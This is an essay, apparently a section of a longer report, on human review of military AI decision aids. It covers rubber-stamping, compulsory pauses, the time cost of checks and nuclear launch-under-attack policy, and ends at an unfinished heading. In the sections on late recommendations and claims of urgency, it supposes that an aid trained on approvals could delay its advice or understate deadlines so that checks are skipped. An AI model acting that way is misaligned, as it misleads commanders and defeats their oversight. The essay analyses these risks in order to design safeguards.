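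Most public information about how soldiers review AI recommendations comes from individual accounts. In the best known, Katrina Manson describes an artillery targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" in Maven. Manson also told GZERO Media that the process was moving so fast that the ability to cross-check was quietly eroding. Her account does not include how many of the accepted targets were wrong. If nearly all were right, the clicking would have done little harm, but the targeter could not have known that from his screen.

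In September 2026, the US Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI, which Military Times covered. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian AI governance researcher, told members that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation, and that AI in Ukraine had cut some decisions from hours to minutes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International warned that such speed makes it hard to establish whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment said AI can also help people verify intelligence.

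The witnesses gave expert opinions rather than measurements. But the commission also heard about a case in which a soldier's own observation led him to hold fire despite an apparently urgent threat. In Kirkuk in 2004, two young men fired a machine gun from a car near an Army squad. The squad's leader, Nick Ellison, made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers not to shoot. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison was close enough to see the man's face, but an analyst watching drone video might not have been able to see it.

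### The argument that people cannot keep up

Hill and Gerras (2026), who teach at the US Army War College, expect human review to break down in intense warfare. Their article, *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, describes a scene from the television comedy *I Love Lucy* in which two women have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that runs too fast for them. They hide the ones they miss in their mouths and clothes. Their supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and has the belt sped up.

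Hill and Gerras think overloaded officers will cope in similar ways. They may approve many recommendations at once, accept the AI's advice without proper scrutiny, or change the system's settings without permission. For example, officers might allow more time for a response, which would give them longer to think but could put that decision out of sync with the rest of an operation. They might also reduce the information on the screen, which would speed up decisions but hide details that could reveal a mistake. The records would still show that a person had approved every strike, so superiors might conclude that the pace was manageable.

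The two authors think it is probably inevitable that armed forces will let AI make lethal decisions without human intervention. They also suggest that an AI designed to limit the risk to people might make more compassionate choices than a person advised by an AI.

They support their case with psychological theory and reported examples rather than tests of human reviewers. One example is the alleged 20-second reviews of AI-generated targets in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that reviewers had only seconds were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of the AI instead reflected the level of confidence its commanders would accept.

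The command-post crews of June 1980 are a counterexample, since they recognised false attack data within minutes by looking at readings straight from the sensors. But they held about a dozen routine conferences a day, whereas US forces in the 2026 war in Iran struck a target every four minutes on average. The chocolate-factory argument is therefore strong against a plan for people to examine every recommendation closely, but weaker if they examine only a few urgent ones and somebody limits how many reach each analyst.

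### What reviewers see changes what they approve

One experiment suggests that people catch more bad requests when they can see the evidence. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each from an AI agent. Half of the requests would have broken the user's instructions, often in a way that only earlier steps revealed. For example, the agent might ask to send a file to an approved accountant after filling it with data that the user had said not to share. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

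| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

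Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Organising those facts may have helped further, but the difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. Even with the best display, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. The reviewers were unpaid volunteers with no deadline, so a commander's staff might do better or worse.

The evidence on the fuller displays came from a recorder that logged the agent's actions without using the agent's account. A military AI system that wrote its own summary of the evidence could leave out the drone video that contradicted its deadline. Automatic summaries can also miss violations. In a separate test, the monitor that supplied the combined-effect statements detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations, so a reviewer who read only those statements would have had no warning of the other 13.

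Thirty-three seconds is less than a tenth of a six-minute window for a single strike. Hill and Gerras could reply that it is still too long when requests arrive at machine speed.

### What a useful human check needs

Analysts need access to the source data before an alert, because finding and opening files could use up the window. The analyst watching the coastal battery could keep a running estimate and update it every few minutes. Suppose that 5 minutes before the alert, the analyst estimated that the crew needed at least 20 more minutes to prepare. At least 15 minutes remain, and the strike takes 6, so the commander has at least 9 minutes to decide instead of the 6 on the aid's display. The analyst made the 20-minute estimate before the aid produced its own, and reading it takes seconds.

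An officer who does not operate the aid should send the request to the analyst through a separate tasking line, without mentioning the aid's deadline. Staff can also ask about batteries for which there is no alert, so that a request does not reveal what the aid has predicted. The analyst should file an estimate before seeing the aid's estimate or talking to other analysts.

Analysts also need the authority to report disagreement directly to the commander. In December 2024 the warship USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet after its crew mistook friendly aircraft for missiles. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the carrier strike group first saw signs of serious trouble when its lawyer noticed friendly markings on a supposed missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Someone outside the firing sequence may be the first to see a contradiction,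 and needs a quick way to report it. A short standard message, such as "Disagree: at least 15 minutes", would be enough.

Analysts who fall behind should be able to mark a deadline as unchecked without being punished. Otherwise, "accept" becomes the easiest way to clear the screen, and the commander cannot tell a checked deadline from an unchecked one.

Finally, analysts need regular practice at making estimates without the aid, because people who only monitor a machine lose the skill of doing its work. Hawley recalls the head of Army air defence asking how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After 2003 the Army added exercises based on the two Patriot accidents and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported that, as of 2017, the Army had not made training much longer and still moved operators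 to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests, crews still made similar mistakes, particularly in situations they had not practised.

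## Does a compulsory pause before approval improve the decision?

A compulsory pause can improve a decision if the person approving it uses the time to test the recommendation. There is little evidence that a pause alone helps. In one experiment, a ten-second wait made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but other attempts to make people stop and think had no clear effect, and extra time sometimes made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer. No published study appears to have tested a pause on officers judging a disputed deadline.

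A compulsory pause, or minimum deliberation period, gives the commander no new information, unlike a second sensor or an analyst. It is appealing because it works the same way whether the AI system's deadline is wrong because of error, enemy deception or misalignment.

### The five-second proposal

The most specific proposal comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group. In April 2026 it asked Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. A commander could waive the rule when a mission required it, but Congress would have to be notified, as it already is for some cyber operations and covert action.

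ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an essay defending a compulsory five-second pause, says the rule would exempt two kinds of defensive system because their targets are projectiles already in flight and physics sets the time available. The first kind, such as Trophy and Iron Fist, is carried on some armoured vehicles and destroys incoming rockets and anti-tank missiles within milliseconds. The second shoots down artillery shells and mortar rounds within seconds of detecting them. By default, the pause would apply to attacks on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft when time is not critical.

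An autonomous weapon now selects and attacks targets by itself. The rule would require a person's decision as well as a five-second pause, and anyone who wanted to remove that person would have to justify it. An AI decision aid already needs a commander's approval, so the rule would add only the pause.

A five-second minimum pause would change little. For the coastal missile battery, five seconds is less than 1.5 per cent of the six-minute decision window. The volunteers who reviewed an AI agent's requests with a full log took a median of 39 seconds without any rule. The alleged 20-second reviews of targets in Gaza were four times as long as the minimum. A decision aid may also recommend a whole plan at once. If one approval covers 40 targets, five seconds allows an eighth of a second per target, so a rule for decision aids would have to specify whether the pause applies to the whole plan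 or to each strike.

The essay opens with an invented scene in which a naval officer approves a strike on a fast boat because her decision aid shows a confidence score of 94 per cent. She has no time to ask what the other 6 per cent contains, or whether the radio signal that the software linked to the boat came from it. Five more seconds would let her think of those questions but not get an answer to either.

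### Where the five seconds comes from

According to ARI, people cannot form even a minimal picture of a situation in under 3 seconds, and their understanding improves until about 7 seconds. It treats 10 seconds as the point beyond which waiting has real drawbacks. Five seconds falls between the 3-second minimum and the 10-second limit.

The lower figures come from research on drivers taking back control of automated cars. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people at an engineering university animated clips of motorway traffic lasting from 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was going slower than their own car, faster, or at the same speed.

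Participants' counts of the cars showed no measurable improvement after 7 seconds, and the positions they gave showed none after 12, but their judgement of relative speed was still improving at 20 seconds. Judging speed is the part of this task most like checking a deadline, because relative speed determines when one vehicle will reach another. The 7-second figure describes how quickly people see where things are, which is easier.

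Less evidence supports the three-second figure. Participants placed cars in the correct lane about as well after 3-second clips as after longer ones. In a pilot test, seven people pressed a key when they felt ready to take over. They took at least 3 seconds, and 12 seconds was generally enough. Participants in the main study who thought they had enough time were not reliably more accurate, so feeling ready was also a poor guide.

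Lu and colleagues conclude that no single lead time suits every situation, because the time people need depends on how complicated the traffic is. Their participants were alert and knew what they would have to do, so the results may underestimate the time a distracted driver needs. A simulator study they cite gives some support to 5 seconds as a minimum, because few people handled a hazard safely with 2 seconds' notice and results were much safer with 5 or 8. A disputed threat is more like the hazard in another study they cite, in which drivers needed at least 8 seconds to notice a hidden pedestrian as reliably as drivers who had been in control throughout.

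The ten-second figure comes from an experiment that used delayed map data, not a pause before firing. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, had 24 people play a foot soldier in a computer simulation and shoot only at enemies. A handheld map showed where friendly soldiers were. In two of the four rounds, the positions on the map were 10 seconds out of date.

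Players still hit more than 90 per cent of enemies when the map lagged, but they shot significantly more friendly soldiers. Telling them about the lag did not help. The outdated positions seem to have made them more willing to shoot at anyone. Bryant and Smith call the 10-second lag "somewhat arbitrary", and they did not test other lengths.

The experiment therefore shows the danger of old information rather than the harm of taking longer to decide. The sensor data and the estimated launch time should keep updating throughout a pause. If the screen freezes when a recommendation appears, a commander who must wait two minutes will approve a strike based on a two-minute-old picture.

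Neither study had participants decide whether a machine's claim was false, so neither supports a particular minimum time for judging a disputed threat. ARI concedes that ten seconds or less was too short for Patriot operators to process a recommendation and override it. It says the crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had that little time, although other accounts give them about a minute. ARI defends five seconds as the least time in which any judgement is possible, and says operators also need training, clear displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

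### Experiments on slowing people down

Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and "time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), which much later work builds on. They tested "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people think before they accept an answer, such as requiring them to commit to their own answer before they see the AI system's. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) report that these features reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but that people often found the most effective ones frustrating.

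Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* that delaying advice, or asking people for a provisional answer first, can make them less likely to accept the advice, whether or not it is correct. A commander who rejects a correct recommendation to strike may lose the ship.

The best evidence that a simple wait helps comes from *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026). Participants answered 30 science questions, each with two possible answers. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI assistant that was right 71 per cent of the time, and then gave a final answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. In one group of 30 people, anyone whose trust was above 8 had to wait ten seconds after seeing the advice before giving a final answer. The wait made them less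 likely to switch from a right answer to the assistant's wrong one.

Conditions under a legal minimum wait would differ from those in this experiment. The participants had already committed to their own answer, so the wait gave them time to compare two answers rather than absorb one. They also learned immediately whether the advice was right, which commanders seldom do.

The wait also applied only when trust was high, whereas a fixed minimum would apply every time. Srinivasan and Thomason did not test a wait on every question, but they found that showing people reasons the advice might be wrong helped less when done every time than when done only at high trust. A military version that paused only overconfident users would have to keep asking them how much they trusted the aid, because the researchers could not reliably infer trust from people's behaviour.

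Doctors took part in other experiments in the study, but not in the one with the wait. They accepted 26 per cent of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower, so even experts make the mistake that the wait is meant to prevent.

Results on other tasks are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. They failed most clearly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

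The type of question may explain the difference. Someone who spends ten more seconds on a science question may remember the answer, but no one can work out from memory whether a patient will become violent or a missile crew will fire. If so, a pause without new evidence would help least with forecasts of enemy action, where commanders most need a check. It might help more with a mistake visible on the screen, such as an aircraft time of 50 minutes where the staff expected 5.

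Poonsiriwong and colleagues also ran their own trial, in which 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an AI assistant that sometimes made manipulative recommendations. Without any warning, participants followed 71.7 per cent of these recommendations. When a separate program warned them as soon as it detected manipulation, the rate fell to 53.7 per cent. When the program also required a written response, the rate was 63.0 per cent, which was not reliably different from either other rate. Requiring a written response therefore does not guarantee better judgement, and a timely warning alone may work as well or better.

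### When more time makes people accept more

The effect of extra time seems to depend on whether people see the AI's answer before making their own decision. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two earlier studies with apparently opposite results. In one, by Rastogi and colleagues, participants saw the AI's prediction at the start, and those with more time were more likely to depart from a wrong prediction. In the other, by Cao and colleagues, participants first made their own decision, and those with more time were more likely to switch to the AI's recommendation.

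Anchoring explains both results. Time pressure keeps people close to their first answer, and extra time lets them move away from it. If commanders see the aid's 12-minute forecast first, a pause may help them doubt it. If they first work out 24 minutes for themselves, the same pause may lead them to abandon a better estimate for the aid's. The solution is to keep the commander's first estimate on record and on the screen, so that the disagreement stays visible if the commander later changes their mind.

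High stakes may also change how people use the time. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked 52 people to diagnose an invented bone disease in pictures of imaginary creatures, first alone and then with AI advice that was wrong on 12 of 40 pictures. For some participants, the disease was life-threatening and mistakes could cost them a larger bonus. This group took longer over each diagnosis with AI advice but relied more on the AI when it was wrong.

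Johnson then looked at cases where a participant had at first been right and the AI was wrong. In the low-stakes group, taking longer by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of keeping the right answer by about 3. Raising the stakes multiplied that effect by 0.32:

3.09 × 0.32 ≈ 1

An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. Johnson interprets the result as showing that people deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated, but these estimates suggest that the benefit of time disappeared rather than reversed. The participants also chose how long to take. People probably spend longer on cases that confuse them, so the study cannot show what a compulsory pause would have done.

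### An empty wait and a pause with a task

An empty wait disables the approval button for a set time. The commander can use that time to think, but can also read something else or just watch the button. The standby rule for Patriot launchers in 2003 had this weakness. A pause with a task ends only when someone has completed a check that could show the deadline is wrong.

One such task is for the commander to record an estimate, as an analyst should, before the screen shows the aid's answer. This takes time. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment under time pressure in which people who saw AI advice before answering were faster than people who had to give their own answer first, and about as accurate.

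Their own experiment suggests a way to improve decisions without adding time. They gave 35 medical staff from six health organisations limited time to decide whether simulated trauma patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In one version, a display gathered each patient's data as it came in and showed the AI's recommendation at the end. By then many participants had already formed a view, and some used the recommendation to check it. Participants made more correct decisions with this version than without AI, and took no longer. The study did not test showing the recommendation first, so the effect of the order is unknown.

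A second task is to answer a question about the plan. Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review an AI system's plans for writing tasks and the resulting drafts. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, while others considered what would happen if a key step changed. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not increase mental effort. Asking both kinds of question worked no better. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so users' opinions may be a poor guide to which task to require.

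For the battery, the question might be, "What must be true for it to fire in 12 minutes?" An officer might answer that the crew already has its orders and that the launcher on the video is real. Each assumption gives the officer something to check. This experiment used writing tasks, which are very different from air strikes, but it comes closest to testing an aid that recommends plans.

The third possibility is to wait for a particular report. Suppose a drone can reach the battery and send a picture in 90 seconds. A fixed one-minute pause would end 30 seconds before the picture arrived, so the commander would gain nothing by waiting. A two-minute pause would leave 30 seconds to look at it. Better still, the pause could end when a person confirms having seen the picture.

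This pause needs an upper limit, because an enemy who jams the drone could otherwise block every approval. With a limit of 3 minutes, the commander would still have 3 of the 6 minutes, and the screen would mark the launcher as unconfirmed. The staff should not treat the missing picture as evidence for or against a launch unless they know why it is missing.

### How a late recommendation uses up the pause

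An aid could make a pause useless by presenting its recommendation late. Suppose the battery really will fire 12 minutes after the aid first detects the raised launcher, the strike takes 6 minutes to order and carry out, and the rules require a 2-minute pause.

| When the aid presents its recommendation | Decision window | Left after the pause |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 2 minutes later | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
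| 4 minutes later | 2 minutes | None |
| 5 minutes later | 1 minute | The pause does not fit |

In the last two cases, the commander has to approve as soon as the pause ends or seek an exemption. The stated deadline is correct, so checking it against the sensors would not reveal a problem. There may be a good reason for the delay, since an aid that spends a few more minutes comparing aircraft and routes may produce a better plan. But if developers reward an aid when commanders approve its recommendations, and commanders approve exempted recommendations more readily, training could teach the aid to make recommendations late without anyone intending it.

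The remedy is to separate the evidence from the recommendation. The first sign of a raised launcher should go to the commander's staff when the sensor detects it, even if the aid has no plan yet. Staff can then start checking it while the aid is planning. The display should also show how long ago the first sign appeared, and software outside the aid should run the timer.

If the timer starts when a recommendation reaches headquarters, a hurried officer can hold it until the two minutes have passed and then hand it to the commander for immediate approval. The timer should start when the person who will approve the recommendation opens the evidence.

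Even then, someone can open 12 recommendations together, wait two minutes and approve them all, which gives an average of 10 seconds for each. Allowing each approver only one timer at a time would prevent this, but it would limit a commander to 30 approvals an hour. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds. At that pace, they would have needed at least two people approving strikes around the clock.

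### Fixed periods and scaled periods

A fixed pause is simple because everyone knows the rule, software can enforce it, and nobody has to classify an action during an alert. But one length cannot suit every action. Two minutes is too long to wait before turning a ship away from danger and may be too short before bombing a building that could contain civilians.

A scaled period is longer for actions that are harder to undo. ARI leaves room for this, since it describes five seconds as a minimum and suggests longer periods where an action is hard to reverse, where many civilians are present or where the target is ambiguous. It gives no figures for these. For the coastal battery, a scale might look like this (the lengths are illustrative):

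| Action | Can the commander undo it? | Minimum pause |
|---|---|---|
| Start aircraft engines or move the ship | Yes | None |
| Jam the battery's radar | Mostly, by switching off the jammer | 30 seconds |
| Strike the battery on open ground | No | 2 minutes |
| Strike it beside houses | No, and civilians may die | 3 minutes and a new picture |

Scaling lets the commander act during the pause. Precautionary steps, meaning reversible actions taken while staff are still checking a warning, need not wait, and some of them give the commander more time to decide. If the aircraft take off and fly towards the battery during a two-minute pause, the strike may take 4 minutes to order and carry out after approval instead of 6, which would make up for the pause. The commander can also approve jamming after 30 seconds, and if it works, the strike may become less urgent.

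Reversible actions still carry risk. The battery's crew may detect the approaching aircraft or the jamming, conclude that an attack has begun and fire earlier than planned. Recalling the aircraft would not undo the crew's reaction, so staff should classify actions partly by how an enemy is likely to interpret them.

A scale of pauses also creates ways to avoid the longest one. An aid, or an officer in a hurry, could describe a strike as a defensive measure or divide it into small steps that each need little or no pause. By the last step, the aircraft are over the target with little fuel and the commander feels pressure to continue. Staff can guard against this by classifying types of action before any alert and by requiring the full pause before the weapon is released, however many smaller approvals came earlier. Time spent on the earlier steps should count towards that pause only if the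 commander already had the evidence for the strike itself.

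## What does checking cost in time, and when is it worth it?

A check that finishes within the decision window does little harm, so a commander should run it unless the aid's claim is almost certainly true. A check that overruns the window could lead to the loss of a ship, so the commander needs more doubt about the claim to justify running it. Somebody has to estimate how much time there is and how likely the claim is to be true. If those estimates come from the aid, a false claim of urgency can lead the commander to skip the check that would have exposed it.

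### Three time budgets

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) reports that US planners allow at least 5 minutes for launching a response. That leaves about 25 minutes at most for sensors to detect the attack, operators to assess it, officers to brief the president, and the president to decide. In *Launch Under Attack*, published on the American defence website War on the Rocks, the MIT researchers Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp estimate that the president would have at most 20 minutes, and could have none if a submarine fired from near the US coast.

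Waiting for radar to confirm a satellite's warning uses up much of that time. The first US missile warning radars, built in the early 1960s, gave about 15 minutes' notice (National Security Archive, 2019). A president who waited for confirmation from radars like those would have 15 − 5 = 10 minutes.

Faster software would add little decision time. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, point out that missile flight time limits how long leaders have to decide in a large attack, so even perfect detection would add only seconds or minutes. They would rather spend effort on reducing false alarms. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, suggests instead that AI in early warning systems could give leaders more time.

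In the coastal missile battery case, the commander has 6 minutes to decide. Suppose a drone needs 4 minutes to get a new picture of the launcher, and an analyst needs 3 to estimate when the crew could fire. Done one after the other, the checks take 7 minutes, which is longer than the commander has. If they start together, both are finished after 4 minutes and the commander has 2 left. This works only if the analyst can start without the drone's picture. If the analyst also needs a minute with the picture once it arrives, the checks take 5 minutes and the commander has 1 left.

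Close-in defence leaves no time for a check. A rocket travelling at 300 metres per second from 150 metres away hits a vehicle in half a second. The navy's Aegis system takes seconds from detection to firing. ARI notes that its human supervisors can still intervene, but they cannot request a new picture. People have to check beforehand, by testing the system and limiting what it may shoot at. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks describes automated air defences as acting without a person, but only within narrow limits that people set in advance.

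### A rule for deciding whether to check

Whether to check depends on six quantities:

- p is the chance that the aid's claim is true.
- d is the chance that the check exposes a false claim.
- M is the harm of acting on a false claim.
- D is the harm that the delay does when the claim is true.
- r is the chance that the check wrongly blocks a true claim.
- B is the harm of blocking a true claim.

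If the commander approves at once, the expected harm is (1 − p)M, because approval does harm only when the claim is false. If the commander checks first, a false claim still gets through with probability 1 − d, and a true claim now carries the cost of delay and the risk of a wrong refusal. The expected harm is then (1 − p)(1 − d)M + p(D + rB). Checking is better than approving at once when:

(1 − p)dM > p(D + rB)

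The left side is the harm that the check prevents, and the right side is the harm that it causes.

Suppose that bombing the wrong thing and failing to stop a real attack are equally bad, so M and B are both 100. The checks expose 80 per cent of false claims and wrongly block 5 per cent of true ones. If the checks run one after the other, they overrun the window by a minute. The ship might still shoot the missile down, so the staff put the harm of that delay, D, at 20. The rule becomes 80(1 − p) > 25p, and checking is worthwhile when p is below 0.76. If the checks run in parallel and finish inside the window, D is 0 and the threshold rises to 0.94.

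The commander can also refuse without checking, with a loss of pB. This is the best choice for very doubtful claims, because a check might let a false claim through.

| How the checks run | Refuse at once | Check first | Approve at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other (D = 20) | p below 0.21 | 0.21 to 0.76 | p above 0.76 |
| In parallel (D = 0) | p below 0.17 | 0.17 to 0.94 | p above 0.94 |

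The quality of the check matters as much as its speed. If an analyst who has already seen the aid's answer exposes only 20 per cent of false claims, the 0.76 threshold falls to 0.44. The harm a mistake would do also matters. If the battery stands beside houses and M is 500, a check that overruns by a minute is worth making up to a threshold of 0.94.

The risk that a check blocks a true warning, r, is easy to forget. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue*, by Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley, recalls the two American privates whose radar detected more than 50 aircraft approaching Pearl Harbor in 1941. After one of them tested the equipment and found no fault, they reported the aircraft to headquarters, which told them the planes were friendly bombers. Within minutes, 353 Japanese aircraft attacked. Repeated false alarms, including any that an enemy stages, raise r.

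Staff may also misjudge p, the chance that the claim is true once the alarm has sounded. Attacks are so rare that a warning system which reports "no attack" is right almost every day, and Falcone and colleagues warn that this record can make operators overconfident in the system. Yet thousands of quiet days provide almost no evidence about p.

Nobody can measure all six quantities precisely, but the rule is still useful because it puts both kinds of error into one comparison. In *Prove It*, McDonnell (2018) complains that the US nuclear policy review of that year treated a surprise attack as a serious threat but did not weigh it against the risk that forces trained for a quick launch would launch by mistake.

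### How a claim of urgency can switch off the check

Suppose staff put p at 0.85 for the coastal battery. The real window is 6 minutes, so the parallel checks fit, the threshold is 0.94, and the commander should check. Now suppose the aid states a window of 3 minutes. The 4-minute drone flight appears to overrun by a minute, D rises from 0 to 20, and the threshold falls to 0.76. Staff who follow the rule correctly will now advise the commander to approve at once. For any p between 0.76 and 0.94, stating this shorter deadline changes the advice from checking to approving, even though the aid's claim looks no more likely to be true.

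An aid that also supplies p can do this more easily, by displaying a confidence of 97 per cent.

A blanket exemption for short windows creates the same problem. Suppose headquarters waives checks whenever the stated window is under 4 minutes. Out of 100 alerts, 10 have windows that short, and the aid wrongly reports that another 10 do. Half of the 20 exempt claims are false. With p at 0.5, the exemption removes checks from the alerts that most need them.

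If windows shorter than 4 minutes are exempt from checking, a false window can escape the check without any intent to deceive, because the errors that shorten a window most are the most likely to put it under the limit. An enemy who learned the limit could time a dummy launcher to produce a window below it. Training that rewards the AI for getting approvals could also push its stated windows below the limit.

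The first remedy is for staff to supply the inputs instead of the aid. They can set D before any alert, for each type of threat and each action, and base p on how often similar claims have turned out to be true. The aid's own confidence score should not enter the calculation.

Headquarters can also decide in advance which threats are exempt from checks. ARI's proposed five-second rule does this for systems that shoot down rockets and shells in flight. But something still has to identify the threat, and it can be wrong. In 2003 the Patriot software classified a British Tornado as an incoming missile, so an exemption for incoming missiles would have applied to that aircraft. The exemption is safer for a weapon that can do little damage when it fires in error, such as a short-range interceptor on a vehicle, which could not reach an airliner even if an aid mislabeled one as a threat.

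Alternatively, the commander could be allowed to skip the check only if a radar whose data bypass the aid was tracking an object in flight, and a simple program calculated that it would hit within a set time. A forecast could never qualify, however short the stated window. If the battery's crew really is about to fire in 3 minutes, the commander would still have to do the check and may lose the chance to strike first. The ship would then have to rely on its own defences. Radar can also be wrong, as apparently happened in 2003, when interference created a false missile track that led to the loss of a US Navy jet.

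Commanders will sometimes need to waive a check for reasons nobody foresaw. They should base the waiver on evidence from outside the aid, because waiving a check on the basis of the aid's countdown has the same effect as the blanket exemption.

### Starting early and taking precautions

Running checks in parallel saves time, and so does doing some of the work before the alert. Chambers and colleagues recommend watching an enemy's routine closely enough to notice when it changes, and starting to prepare options then. A mistake at this stage does limited harm because it sets off planning, not an attack. The main drawback is that the monitoring takes up analysts' time, which other work also needs. Chambers and colleagues also want presidents and senior advisers to rehearse, since an adviser who first learns the procedure during an attack wastes some of the few minutes available.

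A precautionary step can lengthen the window. If the strike aircraft are already on their way and only 4 minutes from the battery, the window grows to 12 − 4 = 8 minutes, which is long enough to run the two checks one after the other.

The other side may read the precaution as preparation for an attack, as a Soviet observer could have done when American bomber crews started their engines in June 1980. For this reason, Falcone and colleagues suggest keeping bombers on the ground after a doubtful warning while quietly readying missiles.

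The decision rule can include this risk. Suppose that sending the aircraft saves the 20 points of harm from delay when the claim is true. When it is false, there is a chance q that the aircraft provoke an attack that would not otherwise have happened, which costs 100. The step is worth taking if:

20p > 100q(1 − p)

The commander can accept a q of up to 20 per cent if the claim is as likely to be true as false, but only about 2 per cent if it has a one-in-ten chance of being true. So although alarming precautions are reversible, they are a poor response to weak warnings. Quiet precautions, such as turning the ship's own radars towards the battery or moving the ship further out, are better.

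Chambers and colleagues describe how precautions can turn into a race. Some reformers want to "de-alert" nuclear missiles, which means making physical changes that prevent their launch for hours or days. In a crisis, each side would have a strong reason to reverse those changes quickly, and a reason to strike before the other had finished. The same problem could affect any precaution that leaves a force exposed until it is complete.

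### The case against launch under attack

The longest-running argument about what commanders lose by waiting concerns launch under attack, which means firing nuclear missiles after sensors detect an incoming attack but before the first warhead lands. The United States added the option to its war plan in 1979. Its land-based missiles sit in silos whose locations Russia knows, and the missiles cannot be recalled once launched.

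The option of firing missiles on a warning alone had critics inside the government from the start. A planning study from about 1960, in the National Security Archive's collection, noted that commanders could recall bombers but not missiles, and questioned whether the United States should use the option. In 1979 William Odom, the White House aide who received several of the false alarms, argued that the warning systems were not good enough and that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. A critique from the Carter administration acknowledged that a president could decide within a few minutes, but argued that no policy should require it.

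In the decision rule, the case for launch under attack depends on D, which is enormous if waiting means losing the ability to retaliate. Montoya and Kemp tried to measure that loss by simulating four Russian attacks on the 400 American silo-based missiles, 10,000 times each. They generously assumed that every Russian warhead worked. About 205 missiles survived when Russia aimed one warhead at each silo, and about 102 survived when it fired all its deployed ballistic missiles. About 1,000 warheads on submarines would also remain.

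Montoya and Kemp add that the surviving missiles would have fewer targets to hit. By their count, striking Russia's nuclear forces would take about 300 of the 400 missiles and leave 100 for everything else. After an all-out Russian attack, those forces' silos and bases would no longer be worth hitting, and 102 missiles would remain for the other targets. On these figures, waiting would barely reduce the United States' power to retaliate, and it would not change the number of warheads landing on American soil. They therefore want the president to wait until sensors confirm a nuclear explosion, which would also show whether an incoming missile carries a live warhead, something neither satellites nor radars can determine.

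### The case for keeping it

In War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, the deterrence researcher Adam Lowther and the Air Force officer Derek Williams reply that the option exists to discourage an attack, not to save missiles. A Russian leader who cannot be sure the silos will still be full has less reason to strike them. Harold Brown made the same argument in 1970, before he became defence secretary. President Reagan's policy was to avoid relying on launch under attack while leaving Soviet planners unsure whether the United States would do it.

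Lowther and Williams also think Russia would attack differently if the missiles could not launch quickly. It could strike, use satellites to see which silos had survived, and strike those again. After the smallest attack in Montoya and Kemp's simulation, for example, a second round would need 205 warheads instead of 400. Lowther and Williams add that conventional cruise missiles could destroy bombers on the ground and submarines in port.

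The argument about repeated strikes is strong against de-alerting but weaker against a policy of waiting for an explosion with the missiles still on alert. A second round from Russian silos would take about another 30 minutes to arrive, and the surviving American missiles could launch within about 5 minutes of an order if the president and the communications links had also survived. Lowther and Williams do not accept this distinction, because they think only de-alerting would convince anyone that the option was gone.

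The two sides also disagree about how much pressure the option creates. An article in War on the Rocks argues that keeping missiles on alert does not shorten the president's time, since the president can always decide not to launch. Chambers and colleagues agree that the president never has to launch, and expect strong pressure to launch only if a massive attack seemed likely to succeed. Falcone and colleagues think the option's existence alone rewards haste, because a president who holds back will have to answer for it if the warning turns out to be true.

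Lowther and Williams stress that in every past false alarm, when one safeguard failed, another worked. Chambers and colleagues judge a mistaken mass launch extremely unlikely, and recommend keeping the option while making forces and communications harder to destroy. McDonnell attributes the safety record to good judgement and luck. A few decades without a disaster cannot settle which view is right, because the record would probably look the same if the yearly risk were one in a thousand.

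### Winnefeld's proposal: decide under attack

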